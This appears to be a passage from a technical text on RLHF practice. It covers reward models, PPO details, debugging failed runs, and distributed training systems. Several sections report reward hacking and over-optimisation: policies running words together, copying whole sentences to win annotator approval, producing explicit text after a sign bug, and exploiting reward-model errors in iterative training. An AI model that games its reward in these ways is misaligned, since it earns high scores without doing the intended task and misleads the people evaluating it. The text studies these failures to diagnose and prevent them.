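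Huang and colleagues initialized the value model as a copy of the reward model. A value model with random weights makes poor predictions, which lead PPO to make poor updates to the policy. A copy of the reward model already gives sensible scores to finished summaries. They cite earlier work by Noukhovitch and colleagues for the claim that this initialization improves the first updates and keeps the policy from drifting as far.

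The value model, copied from the reward model, also inherits its meaningless outputs at positions where the summary is unfinished. In the summary ending "leave me alone?", the output rises by about two points at "alone" and another two at the question mark. If PPO uses these outputs as predictions of the final reward, it credits both tokens with large improvements and makes them more likely. Training the value model gradually corrects this. The code also subtracts the batch's average advantage from each token's advantage, which removes credit that all tokens share. Still, a flaw in the reward model can affect the policy through both the score and the value model, and replacing the reward model halfway through a run would fix only the score.

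### Reward whitening

Reward whitening is an optional step that keeps rewards on a steady scale. The code computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of all the per-token rewards in a batch and replaces each reward $R_t$ with

$$R'_t = \frac{R_t-\mu}{s}+\mu$$

Huang and colleagues trained policies with and without whitening. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. Whitening therefore lowered the overall win rate mainly by shortening the summaries. A group that compared two libraries without checking this setting could mistake the difference in win rate for a difference in quality.

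The formula may explain the shorter summaries, though the experiment did not test this. Suppose that every summary in a batch has 40 tokens and a score of 2.87, with no KL penalty. The first 39 tokens have a reward of 0 and the last has 2.87, so $\mu = 0.072$ and $s = 0.448$. After whitening, the last token's reward is 6.32 and every other token's is −0.09. The total is still 2.87, but each extra token now brings a small penalty instead of a reward of 0. If the average score is negative, each extra token brings a small positive reward, so the effect could change direction as the policy improves.

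### A weak reward model and two failed runs

Huang and colleagues tested their reward models on human comparisons left out of training. These comparisons were harder than the training data because they covered 241 different pairings of the models that wrote the summaries, while the training data covered 47.

| Test | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all validation comparisons | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
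| Accuracy on batch 11 | 50.8% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on batch 13 | 77.1% | 70.8% | 74.5% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

The smallest model's overall accuracy was only slightly lower than the others', but it did no better than chance on batch 11 and agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance. It also did best of the three on batch 13, so someone who had tested only on that batch would have chosen it.

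Two of the four 1B policies then failed. They reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from the SFT model and earned more reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty. At a coefficient of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points, so the reward model's scores must have risen by more than that. GPT-3.5 picked these policies' summaries over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One policy had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

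This is over-optimisation, which may have happened because the reward model was too weak, the penalty was too small, or PPO's early samples happened to push training in a bad direction. The accuracy of the four 1B reward models varied by only about 0.2 percentage points, so it couldn't be used to predict which policies would fail. The reward PPO was optimising didn't reveal the problem either, because it had increased.

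### The bug that flipped two signs

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy style when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* explains that this would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed coherent.

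With the KL penalty, the correct reward is $r-\beta k$, where $k$ is the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Reversing the sign of the whole expression gives $-r+\beta k$, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model. Also reversing the sign of the penalty gives $-r-\beta k$, where the penalty is correct but $r$ still has the wrong sign.

| Reward that PPO maximises | What training favours | Expected output |
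|---|---|---|
| $r-\beta k$ | High scores, close to the reference model | Fluent and positive |
| $-r+\beta k$ | Low scores, far from the reference model | Incoherent |
| $r+\beta k$ | High scores, far from the reference model | Incoherent |
| $-r-\beta k$ | Low scores, close to the reference model | Fluent and as bad as possible |

The last row matches what happened. The bug turns the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, by which the best policy rescales the reference model's probabilities, into $e^{-r/\beta}$. If the reference model finds two sentences equally likely, their scores are 1 and −1, and $\beta$ is 0.5, correct training makes the better sentence about 55 times as likely as the worse one. The bug reverses this ratio. Both sentences are normal English, because the reference model still determines which texts are plausible.

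Annotators had instructions to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, even if they were cheerful. The reward model therefore gave such text very low scores, which the bug turned into very high rewards, and the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. If people were still labelling the policy's output at that stage, every correct label would have trained the reward model to score this text even lower, which would have increased the policy's reward for writing it.

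The researchers were asleep and discovered the bug only when training had finished. They suggested letting any annotator halt a run, just as Toyota workers can pull a cord to stop the assembly line. An automatic alarm for high KL divergence would probably have missed the bug, since the penalty still kept the policy close to the reference model. The reward model would also have passed an accuracy test, because it had learned the labels correctly.

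#### When the final evaluation has the same flaw

People who read the output of the 2019 run could see that something was wrong, but in the same project's summarisation experiments, the evaluation hid the problem. Annotators had instructions to penalise inaccurate summaries but not copied ones, and they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences. The policies learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Annotators from the same company preferred the results to human-written summaries on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. OpenAI disagreed, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

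This project had succeeded according to its final evaluation. But the instructions were flawed, and every later stage, including that evaluation, reproduced the flaw.

Even an obvious defect can have several possible causes. If a policy's summaries are too long, the SFT model may never have learned to stop, the annotators may prefer long summaries, or the reward model may have exaggerated a slight preference for length. The KL penalty may also be too weak to keep the policy close to the SFT model. Raising the penalty would shorten the summaries in most of these cases, so researchers can't tell from a successful fix which cause was responsible.

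### Reward models that pass the same test

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that running an ordinary accuracy test on a reward model before using it reveals little. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

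These reward models were nearly interchangeable on their test data, but they disagreed about the outputs that optimisation selects. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time. Reward models generally overrated their own top choices, and models from the same pretraining run shared part of that error. Training a policy with PPO made the reward models disagree more, especially with a weak KL penalty. The preference data had not determined how to score the new kinds of text that the policy produced, so the reward models scored that text differently.

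Averaging several reward models removes some of these errors. In Reddit summarization with the largest models, outputs selected by a single reward model beat the SFT model's outputs 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five raised this to 87.3% when its members shared a pretraining run and to 90% when they came from different runs. But an ensemble does not remove errors that all its members share. In the preference data for a chatbot, about 8% of answers were formatted as lists. After PPO, roughly half of the chatbot's answers were, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that maximizes the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

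An ensemble also needs a correction that a single reward model doesn't. Because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set a zero point, one model may score both answers to a question around 5 while another scores them around −5. The median or minimum of such scores doesn't measure quality. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two answers' scores towards zero.

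#### Benchmarks and base models

Researchers who don't want to train a reward model can download one and choose it by its score on a public benchmark, but these scores don't always predict how well RLHF will work. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, then the main benchmark, were correlated with worse results after RLHF.

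Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder replacement, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the reward model has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. They tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy. Average results on seven other tests correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among answers in this way.

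A reward model's benchmark score was much less informative for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained one starting policy, the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and a DPO version of it scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about as well as the DPO version.

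Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even when the reward model had one of the highest benchmark scores. Some of these reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3, though both descend from the same pretrained Llama model. Changing the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the prompts used in PPO.

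Malik and colleagues did not establish why a shared origin matters so much. All 17 reward models used the policy's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so mismatched tokens can't explain the effect. Malik and colleagues recommend training one's own base model with the recipe of a top reward model. Their result means that two sound components can fail when combined, which someone debugging a run won't discover by testing each one alone.

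Bad data on one subject can affect how a model handles others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), further training on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed a leading reward model's preferences in seven other domains. The effect was more complete than when the same data was used to train the underlying language model. A corrupted batch of labels about one subject could therefore cause bad behaviour in another, and checking the labels for that second subject would find nothing wrong.

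### Repeated rounds of training

Bai and colleagues retrained the reward model roughly every week on comparisons of the improved policy's outputs. Retraining this way should correct errors in the reward model's scores, but it also creates a loop, because the policy's mistakes determine what the next reward model learns from. Two recent studies reach different conclusions about whether the loop helps.

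Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse how it can fail. They point out that each answer has two effects on the policy's future reward. It earns a score now, and it changes the next reward model. A policy that took both into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\ I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's weights if answer $y$ counts slightly more in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction in weight space that raises the policy's average reward. Their product is positive if training on the answer would make the reward model score the policy higher. PPO uses only the first term.

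In a simplified version, where the reward model learns true values directly, the second term becomes the correction $-(r_\phi-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi\rVert^2$, with $U$ for the answer's true value. If the reward model gives 8 to an answer that is worth 3, the correction is −5 times a positive number, which steers the policy away from overrated answers that it would otherwise learn to produce. Gauthier and colleagues call the failure that occurs without the correction "alignment collapse". The policy exploits an error in the reward model, and retraining on that narrow range of outputs strengthens the errors instead of removing them.

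They demonstrated this in an artificial problem with a known answer. The policy had to find a single peak in a ten-dimensional space, with a small neural network as the reward model. Each of the 4,000 rounds added five new samples to a store that held only the latest 50. The uncorrected policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected one settled on it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and a larger reward model helped considerably even without the correction.

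The evidence from language models is more limited. A policy based on Llama 3.2 1B was trained for 500 rounds with a language model as the annotator, and another model judged answers to 817 questions. Corrected training won 440 comparisons against the standard method, lost 256 and tied 121. But this correction used the annotator to assess how overconfident the reward model was before choosing each answer. A version that instead estimated the error from changes between successive reward models won only 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. Training adjusted only the reward model's last layer, which limits its capacity and probably makes collapse more likely. All these comparisons were between trained models, so they don't show whether standard training made the policy worse than it was at the start.

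In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds of RLHF. They ran four rounds, mostly with eight seeds per method, and used a large reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's human labels as the annotator. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, true quality stayed positive even at high divergences, although some over-optimisation remained.

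The most robust method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the SFT model each time. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although other policies were improving by then.

These findings are compatible because Gauthier and colleagues' artificial problem discarded old samples and never restarted the policy, which is close to the choices that did badly in Wolf and colleagues' tests. Pooling keeps examples of earlier mistakes in the training data, and restarting removes any bad behavior the policy has learned. Neither study used human annotators, whose standards may also change between rounds.

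### Tests that isolate a fault

To find out why a run failed, a researcher needs experiments that change one thing at a time. The studies above suggest several, and the first two take minutes.

| Test | Expected result | Where to look if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the ratio and the KL divergence before the first update | 1 and 0, apart from rounding | Dropout, padding, or differences between the generation and training software |
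| Compute the full reward for a few good and bad outputs | The good ones earn more | Signs, the position of the score, normalisation |
| Run PPO on a known reward | The known reward rises | PPO, the value model, the KL penalty |
| Train a reward model on choices made with the known reward, then run PPO on it | Nearly the same result | Reward model training, too few comparisons |
| Rescore saved outputs with a reward model from another pretraining run | Both reward models report an improvement | Errors peculiar to the first reward model |
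| Restart from the SFT model with the current reward model | Quality improves again | The reward model or its data |

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used a known reward, a classifier that scored whether a text sounded like a positive product review. Ziegler and colleagues first ran PPO directly on the classifier's output. Then they used the classifier instead of a person to choose between texts, trained a reward model on those choices and ran PPO again. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the second method did nearly as well as the first. If only the second had failed, they would have known to look at the reward model or its data.

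A known reward also allows a comparison with the best possible policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many samples from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training episodes, their policies were well short of this optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap, so the shortfall came mainly from too little training, not a bug. A test with a known reward would have exposed the reversed signs at once, since the classifier's score would have fallen. It can't detect bad instructions to labelers, because it uses no human labels.

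Huang and colleagues published the SFT model, reward model and final policy for every size and seed, which makes it easier for another group to test one of its own components by swapping it into a working pipeline. The replacement has to use the same tokens and a similar scale of scores. Given the results of Malik and colleagues, a failure after swapping in a reward model from a different base model doesn't prove that the reward model is bad. Retraining the reward model from the published SFT model would be a fairer test.

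The judge of the final outputs should be independent too. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data and with a separate language model, PaLM 2. They found more over-optimisation with PaLM 2, probably because it had not been trained on the same labels.

A very large KL divergence during training usually means a bug or a broken model, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty and different seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they adjusted the penalty automatically, raising $\beta$ by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when it was below. This makes runs easier to compare but hides the warning sign. $\beta$ then becomes the value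 to monitor, because a continued rise means training is still pushing the policy away from the reference model.

Finally, confirming a fix takes more than one successful run. Two of the four 1B policies in the Reddit experiment failed with the same code and settings as the two that worked. If half of all runs fail, a useless change will appear to fix the problem half the time when tested with one run, and four runs in a row will succeed by luck about 6% of the time.

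## Running several large models at once

Running an experiment four times to confirm a fix is expensive, because even one PPO run usually needs more memory than a single processor has. The policy, value model, reference model and reward model all take part in every step. Researchers spread the models over several GPUs (the processors that train and run neural networks). Software has to move prompts, answers, scores and new weights between the GPUs in the right order, so implementing RLHF involves distributed systems engineering as well as machine learning.

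### Memory for four models

A frozen model needs about 2 bytes per parameter, so one with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB. Training takes eight times as much. *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter for training with Adam, the usual optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights). *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the breakdown:

$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{weights}}+\underbrace{2}_{\text{gradients}}+\underbrace{4}_{\text{precise copy of the weights}}+\underbrace{8}_{\text{Adam's running averages}}=16$$

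The precise copy is there because many updates are too small to register in a 2-byte number. With 7 billion parameters each, the policy and the value model take 112 GB each, and the frozen reference and reward models add 14 GB each:

$$112+112+14+14=252\ \text{GB}$$

Most of the experiments below use A100 or H100 GPUs, which usually have 80 GB of memory each, so this run needs at least four. Four GPUs leave 68 GB for activations (intermediate results that training keeps until it has computed the gradients) and for the generation cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't process them again. With 70 billion parameters per model, the total is 2,520 GB, which requires 32 GPUs before counting any activations.

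Simpler methods save much of this memory. All figures below are for 7-billion-parameter models, in GB.

| Method | Policy | Value model | Reference model | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 112 | none | 14 | 14 | 140 |
| GRPO with a program as the reward | 112 | none | 14 | none | 126 |
| DPO | 112 | none | 14 | none | 126 |
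| PPO with adapters | 15 | 15 | shared with the policy | 14 | 44 |

Because DPO's preference pairs are fixed, researchers can also compute the reference model's probabilities once in advance and unload that model, which reduces the memory needed to 112 GB.

Adapter training, usually by a method called LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source libraries, this cuts the number of trained parameters by more than 99%. If 1% of the parameters are trained, they take about 1.1 GB at 16 bytes each, and the frozen weights take another 14 GB. Switching off the policy's adapter restores the starting model, which can serve as the reference. The whole set fits on one 80 GB GPU, but in *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn that adapters can reduce a model's performance.

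### Where a synchronous step waits

In synchronous training, each stage starts only when the previous one has finished. Hu and colleagues timed a PPO step on 1,024 prompts with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and 16 A800 GPUs. They gave four GPUs each to the policy, the value model and the generation engine, and two each to the reference and reward models. The last column below follows from that allocation of GPUs.

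| Stage | Work | Seconds | GPUs that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | A copy of the policy writes the answers | 263 | 4 |
| Score | The other models process the finished answers | 33 | up to 12 |
| Compute advantages | Simple arithmetic on scores and predictions | not listed separately | few or none |
| Update | The policy and the value model train | 171 | 8 |
| Copy weights | The generation engine receives the new policy | 4 | up to 8 |

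For more than half of the step, 12 of the 16 GPUs are idle. Over the whole step, at most about 38% of the available GPU time goes into useful work.

This setup keeps two copies of the policy because training software is slow at generating text. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that vLLM, a popular generation engine, produced short outputs from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as Hugging Face's transformers, a popular training library.

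Training and generation also suit different ways of dividing a model. Training is limited mostly by computation, so splitting a 7-billion-parameter model into eight parts over eight GPUs can work well. Generation is limited mostly by how fast a GPU can read the weights from memory. In *HybridFlow*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a model of this size in eight parts on 16 GPUs. Generation took 60% less time when they split the model into two parts instead of eight and ran more copies.

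### The generation bottleneck

A language model can't start on a token until it has chosen the previous one, so a long answer takes a long time however many GPUs are free. Generating many answers at once helps, because the GPU can read the weights once per step for all of them. Hugging Face estimated how long one H100 needs to generate 512 rollouts (eight answers to each of 64 prompts), using measured speeds of about 6,300 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,200 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

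| Tokens per rollout | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8,000 | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 32,000 | 45 minutes | 3.7 hours |

With eight GPUs, the slowest case still takes about 28 minutes per training step. These figures are for reasoning training, in which models write long chains of thought before they answer. Short RLHF answers take far less time. At the same speed, the smaller model would generate 512 Reddit summaries of 53 tokens in about four seconds, and 512 chatbot answers of 500 tokens in about 40 seconds. Generation can still be the longest stage in RLHF, as it was in Hu and colleagues' timings.

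Unequal answer lengths make the wait worse. In reasoning training, answers to the same prompt can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. As the shorter answers finish, the generation engine can start on other prompts, but GRPO can't compute the group's mean reward until the last answer is complete.

### Sharing GPUs or separating them

One solution is to alternate generation and training on the same GPUs. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) describes an early system that switches between a training mode and a generation mode. The new weights are already on the right machines, so copying them takes little time, although the software may need to rearrange them. The drawback is that generation and training cannot run at the same time.

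The alternative is to give each engine its own GPUs, which requires a second copy of the policy and a fast way to update it. Both engines can then work continuously, but only if training can use older answers. Otherwise, training still has to wait for new ones, as Hu and colleagues' timings show.

Sheng and colleagues compared ways of assigning the four models in synchronous PPO to GPUs, using up to 128 A100s. Putting all four on the same GPUs was fastest with 16 to 64 GPUs. With 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, separate placement was fastest, with 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the value model and 16 for each of the other two. A group with one or two machines should therefore probably start with shared GPUs. The comparison doesn't include the extra speed that separate GPUs offer when generation and training overlap.

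### The rollout buffer

The generation engine puts finished rollouts in a buffer and the training engine takes them from there, so generation and training can overlap. In the simplest version, generation stays one batch ahead. Suppose generating a batch takes four minutes, scoring and training on it take three, and copying the weights takes no time.

| Minutes | Generation GPUs | Training GPUs |
|---|---|---|
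| 0–4 | Write batch 1 with policy version 0 | Wait |
| 4–8 | Write batch 2 with version 0 | Train on batch 1, which gives version 1 |
| 8–12 | Write batch 3 with version 1 | Train on batch 2, which gives version 2 |
| 12–16 | Write batch 4 with version 2 | Train on batch 3, which gives version 3 |

Generation of batch 3 starts at minute 8, when the generation engine has just received version 1 of the policy. Training on the batch starts at minute 12. The policy has reached version 2 by then, so the batch is one version old. From the first update on this batch, PPO's probability ratio must compare version 2 with version 1. In return, a new batch is ready every four minutes instead of every seven.

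The actual gain is usually smaller, because splitting a fixed number of GPUs between jobs leaves fewer for each. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter summariser on four A100s about 25% faster this way, with the same win rate. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained about 40% faster and did equally well when judged by GPT-4.

Some libraries let the buffer hold several batches, and a few set no limit. A deeper buffer keeps both sides busy when answer lengths vary, but the data get older.

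### Getting new weights to the generation engine

A 7-billion-parameter policy takes up 14 GB, and a 70-billion-parameter one takes up 140 GB. In Hu and colleagues' 2024 tests, copying took 4 seconds for the smaller model and 112 seconds for the larger. According to a Hugging Face survey, the most common method in 2026, a direct broadcast between GPUs, takes 100 to 500 milliseconds for models with 7 billion parameters or more, and a version that packs many weights into each message takes about 20 milliseconds. With adapters, the software can send only the trained matrices, which are often about 50 MB and take less than a millisecond to send.

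The software also needs a rule for handling unfinished answers when new weights arrive. Many libraries let the whole batch finish first. Others stop accepting new prompts and wait for the current answers to finish, or interrupt the answers and resume them under the new weights. PipelineRL, a library from ServiceNow, changes the weights between two tokens and pauses for only a few milliseconds. A long answer can then begin under one version of the policy and end under another, so training needs the probability each token had when the engine generated it.

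### What stale rollouts do to training

Rollouts from an earlier policy are less reliable for improving the current one. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured this effect on the Reddit summarisation task with a 410-million-parameter policy. They generated between 1 and 64 small batches at a time and trained on all of them before generating more, so the last batch came from a policy up to 63 updates old. PPO did about equally well with one and two batches, but its win rate fell as the number grew further.

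Online DPO tolerated old data best and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount with 64 batches. In this method, the policy writes two new answers, the reward model picks the better one, and the DPO loss trains on the pair. Larger policies also tolerated old data better, but larger reward models didn't help. A reward model from Huang and colleagues' Reddit experiment both supplied the preference labels and evaluated the results, so these findings have the usual weakness of simulated annotators.

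The damage can come from a small part of the data. Training corrects for age by weighting each rollout by its probability ratio. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few rollouts with very large weights can dominate an update. They track this with the effective sample size, for which the standard formula is:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

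Here $w_i$ is the weight of rollout $i$. In a batch of 100 rollouts, if 99 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 8.5. The method reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and it kept training stable on data up to 128 steps old in mathematics and general reasoning.

The learning rate matters because it determines how far the policy moves while the data age. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between weight copies on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The highest stable rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between copies. If the limit is 0.000002 with a copy every 4 updates, it is about 0.0000005 with a copy every 16.

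Lowering the learning rate too little only postpones the failure. Among the runs that collapsed in Song and colleagues' experiments, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the reward suddenly dropped, so a configuration that passes a short test can still fail in the full run. The experiments used plain GRPO with automatically checked answers and no correction for old data, so the exact relationship may not hold for PPO with a learned reward model.

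Hugging Face describes three ways to handle stale rollouts, which libraries often combine.

| Method | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject old rollouts | Label each rollout with its policy version and drop it past a set age | Wastes the computation that produced it |
| Limit the buffer | Stop generating when too many rollouts are waiting | Leaves generation GPUs idle |
| Reweight | Multiply a rollout's effect by the probability ratio, usually with a cap | Makes updates noisier |

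*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids the problem by overlapping generation and training only within a step. Training starts on the first finished answers while the engine is still producing the rest, and every answer comes from the latest weights.

### How OpenRLHF and HybridFlow coordinate the models

OpenRLHF combines existing software. Ray, a system for running programs across many machines, assigns each model to its GPUs. vLLM generates the answers, and DeepSpeed trains the policy and value model. Half of the 16 libraries in Hugging Face's survey use Ray. It can restart a part that crashes, but it is another complicated system to maintain.

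Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF with a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that they had tuned themselves. With 7-billion-parameter models, generation took 263 seconds per step in OpenRLHF, compared with 590 in DeepSpeed-Chat. Training took longer, at 171 seconds compared with 126, because fewer GPUs were available for it. Overall, OpenRLHF completed each step 1.8 times as fast.

HybridFlow addresses the difficulty of changing the algorithm. In many earlier systems, every GPU ran its own program, which included instructions for sending data to other models. This was fast, but adding or removing a model meant rewriting the programs of all the models that exchanged data with it. A single central program is easier to change, but it is slow if it must direct every operation on every GPU.

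Sheng and colleagues use a central program only to coordinate between models, which takes few messages. The program might start the policy's generation step, pass the answers to the reward model and then start the update. Within each model, the GPUs coordinate among themselves. The central program for PPO takes eight lines of code, and adding the separate cost model from Safe RLHF takes five more.

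HybridFlow also generates and trains on the same GPUs, and it splits the policy differently for each job. It arranges the parts so that each GPU can reuse weights it already holds, which shortened the switch between training and generation by up to 89% for a 70-billion-parameter policy. It includes a program that searches for the fastest way to assign the models to GPUs. Four models can share or separate their GPUs in 15 ways, and for each way the program also has to choose how many GPUs each group gets and how to split each model. The open-source library verl is based on this design.

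### Overlapping the stages of PPO

*OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces waiting in PPO-based RLHF partly by sending the policy's answer to the reward model in pieces, so the reward model can process the beginning while the policy writes the rest. The score still depends on the complete answer, so this doesn't change the update.

Second, the system starts a few more prompts than it needs, trains on the first answers to finish, and carries the others over to the next step. This changes training slightly, because slow answers arrive late and an older policy generated part of them. In the reported measurements, 78% of answers weren't delayed and 20% were delayed by one step. The system also reduces the number of extra prompts when the reward stops improving.

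With 7-billion-parameter models on eight H200s, OPPO reached the same reward as Hugging Face's TRL library in 2,300 minutes instead of 4,300. In a separate breakdown, TRL took 4,200 minutes. Sending answers in pieces reduced this to 3,500, and carrying slow answers over to later steps reduced it to 2,700. The final policies scored about the same on five standard tests.

| Measured by | Models and hardware | Comparison | Speed-up |
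|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 7 billion, 16 A800s | OpenRLHF against DeepSpeed-Chat | 1.8× |
| Hu and colleagues | 70 billion, 32 A800s | OpenRLHF against DeepSpeed-Chat | 2.3× |
| Sheng and colleagues | 7 billion, 128 A100s | HybridFlow against OpenRLHF | 1.7× |
| Sheng and colleagues | 70 billion, up to 128 A100s | HybridFlow against three systems, on average | 9.6× |
| Yan and colleagues | 7 billion, 8 H200s | OPPO against TRL | 1.9× |
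| Yan and colleagues | 3 billion, 8 A100s | OPPO against TRL | 2.5× |

These figures depend heavily on the system chosen for comparison. The 9.6× average includes NeMo-Aligner, whose generation engine lacked a cache. When Yan and colleagues compared OPPO with stronger systems, OPPO took 100 seconds per step, AReaL took 110, and two configurations of verl took 120 and 125. This reduced OPPO's advantage to between 10% and 26%. To be fair to older systems, Sheng and colleagues forced all answers to the same length, which removed the delays caused by unusually long answers. In all these tests, the developers of the winning system ran the comparison.

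### What this costs researchers

Each of these designs adds settings. Hu and colleagues' example command for a 70-billion-parameter PPO run includes more than ten that concern only hardware and memory, such as the number of GPUs for each model and which models share them. Some settings that seem to affect only speed can also change the trained policy. If the buffer allows samples from several versions of the policy, the age of the data depends on how fast each machine works, so the same code and random seed can give a different result on another cluster.

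Debugging is harder because a run can continue without learning anything useful. In *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out that errors in feedback, or differences between generation and training, affect the data the next policy produces. A falling reward may therefore come from old rollouts, a failed weight copy or the algorithm itself. Nearly all of the 14 frameworks they compared could save and restore a run, but only three had a way to plan the computing resources it needs. In July 2026, the verl project released RL-Insight, which shows training measurements alongside the state of the generation and training services.

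Cost limits how many groups can do this research. The 4,300-minute TRL run used eight H200s for three days. Comparing two algorithms with five seeds each would occupy that machine for a month, or about 16 days with OPPO. Training agents for long tasks takes much more compute. *BugPilot* (2025) used 64 H100s for 50 hours, or 3,200 GPU-hours, for 25 steps of reinforcement learning on software bugs.

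*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training models with automatically checked rewards (RLVR) on one or a few GPUs. Published methods often came from work on models ten times as large, and the papers left out the failures. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This is one practitioner's experience with RLVR, but small groups doing RLHF have the same problem with scale. They can study DPO, adapters or small policies on their own hardware, but they can't check whether their findings hold for full PPO training of a 70-billion-parameter model.

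## When the generation and training engines disagree

Separate generation and training engines assign slightly different probabilities to the next token, even when given the same weights and text. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch. PPO and GRPO use ratios of these probabilities, so a difference between the engines affects the calculation as if the policy had changed.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

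Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Take a number format that keeps three significant digits, and add 1,000, 4 and 4:

$$(1000+4)+4 \to 1000+4 \to 1000, \qquad 1000+(4+4) \to 1000+8 \to 1010$$

The exact sum is 1,008. BF16, the usual format for these models, keeps eight binary digits, which is about as coarse as this example.

The engines add numbers in different orders partly because they use different kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. The order also depends on how many texts the GPU processes together. With a small batch, a kernel may split one long sum among several GPU cores to keep them all busy, while with a large batch each core can handle whole sums. Generation produces one token at a time for a changing set of answers, while training processes all the tokens of finished answers at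 once, so the engines would often add in different orders even if they used the same kernels.

The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), measured the effect on generation alone. It gave a 235-billion-parameter model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and always took the most probable token, which should have produced 1,000 identical answers. It got 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

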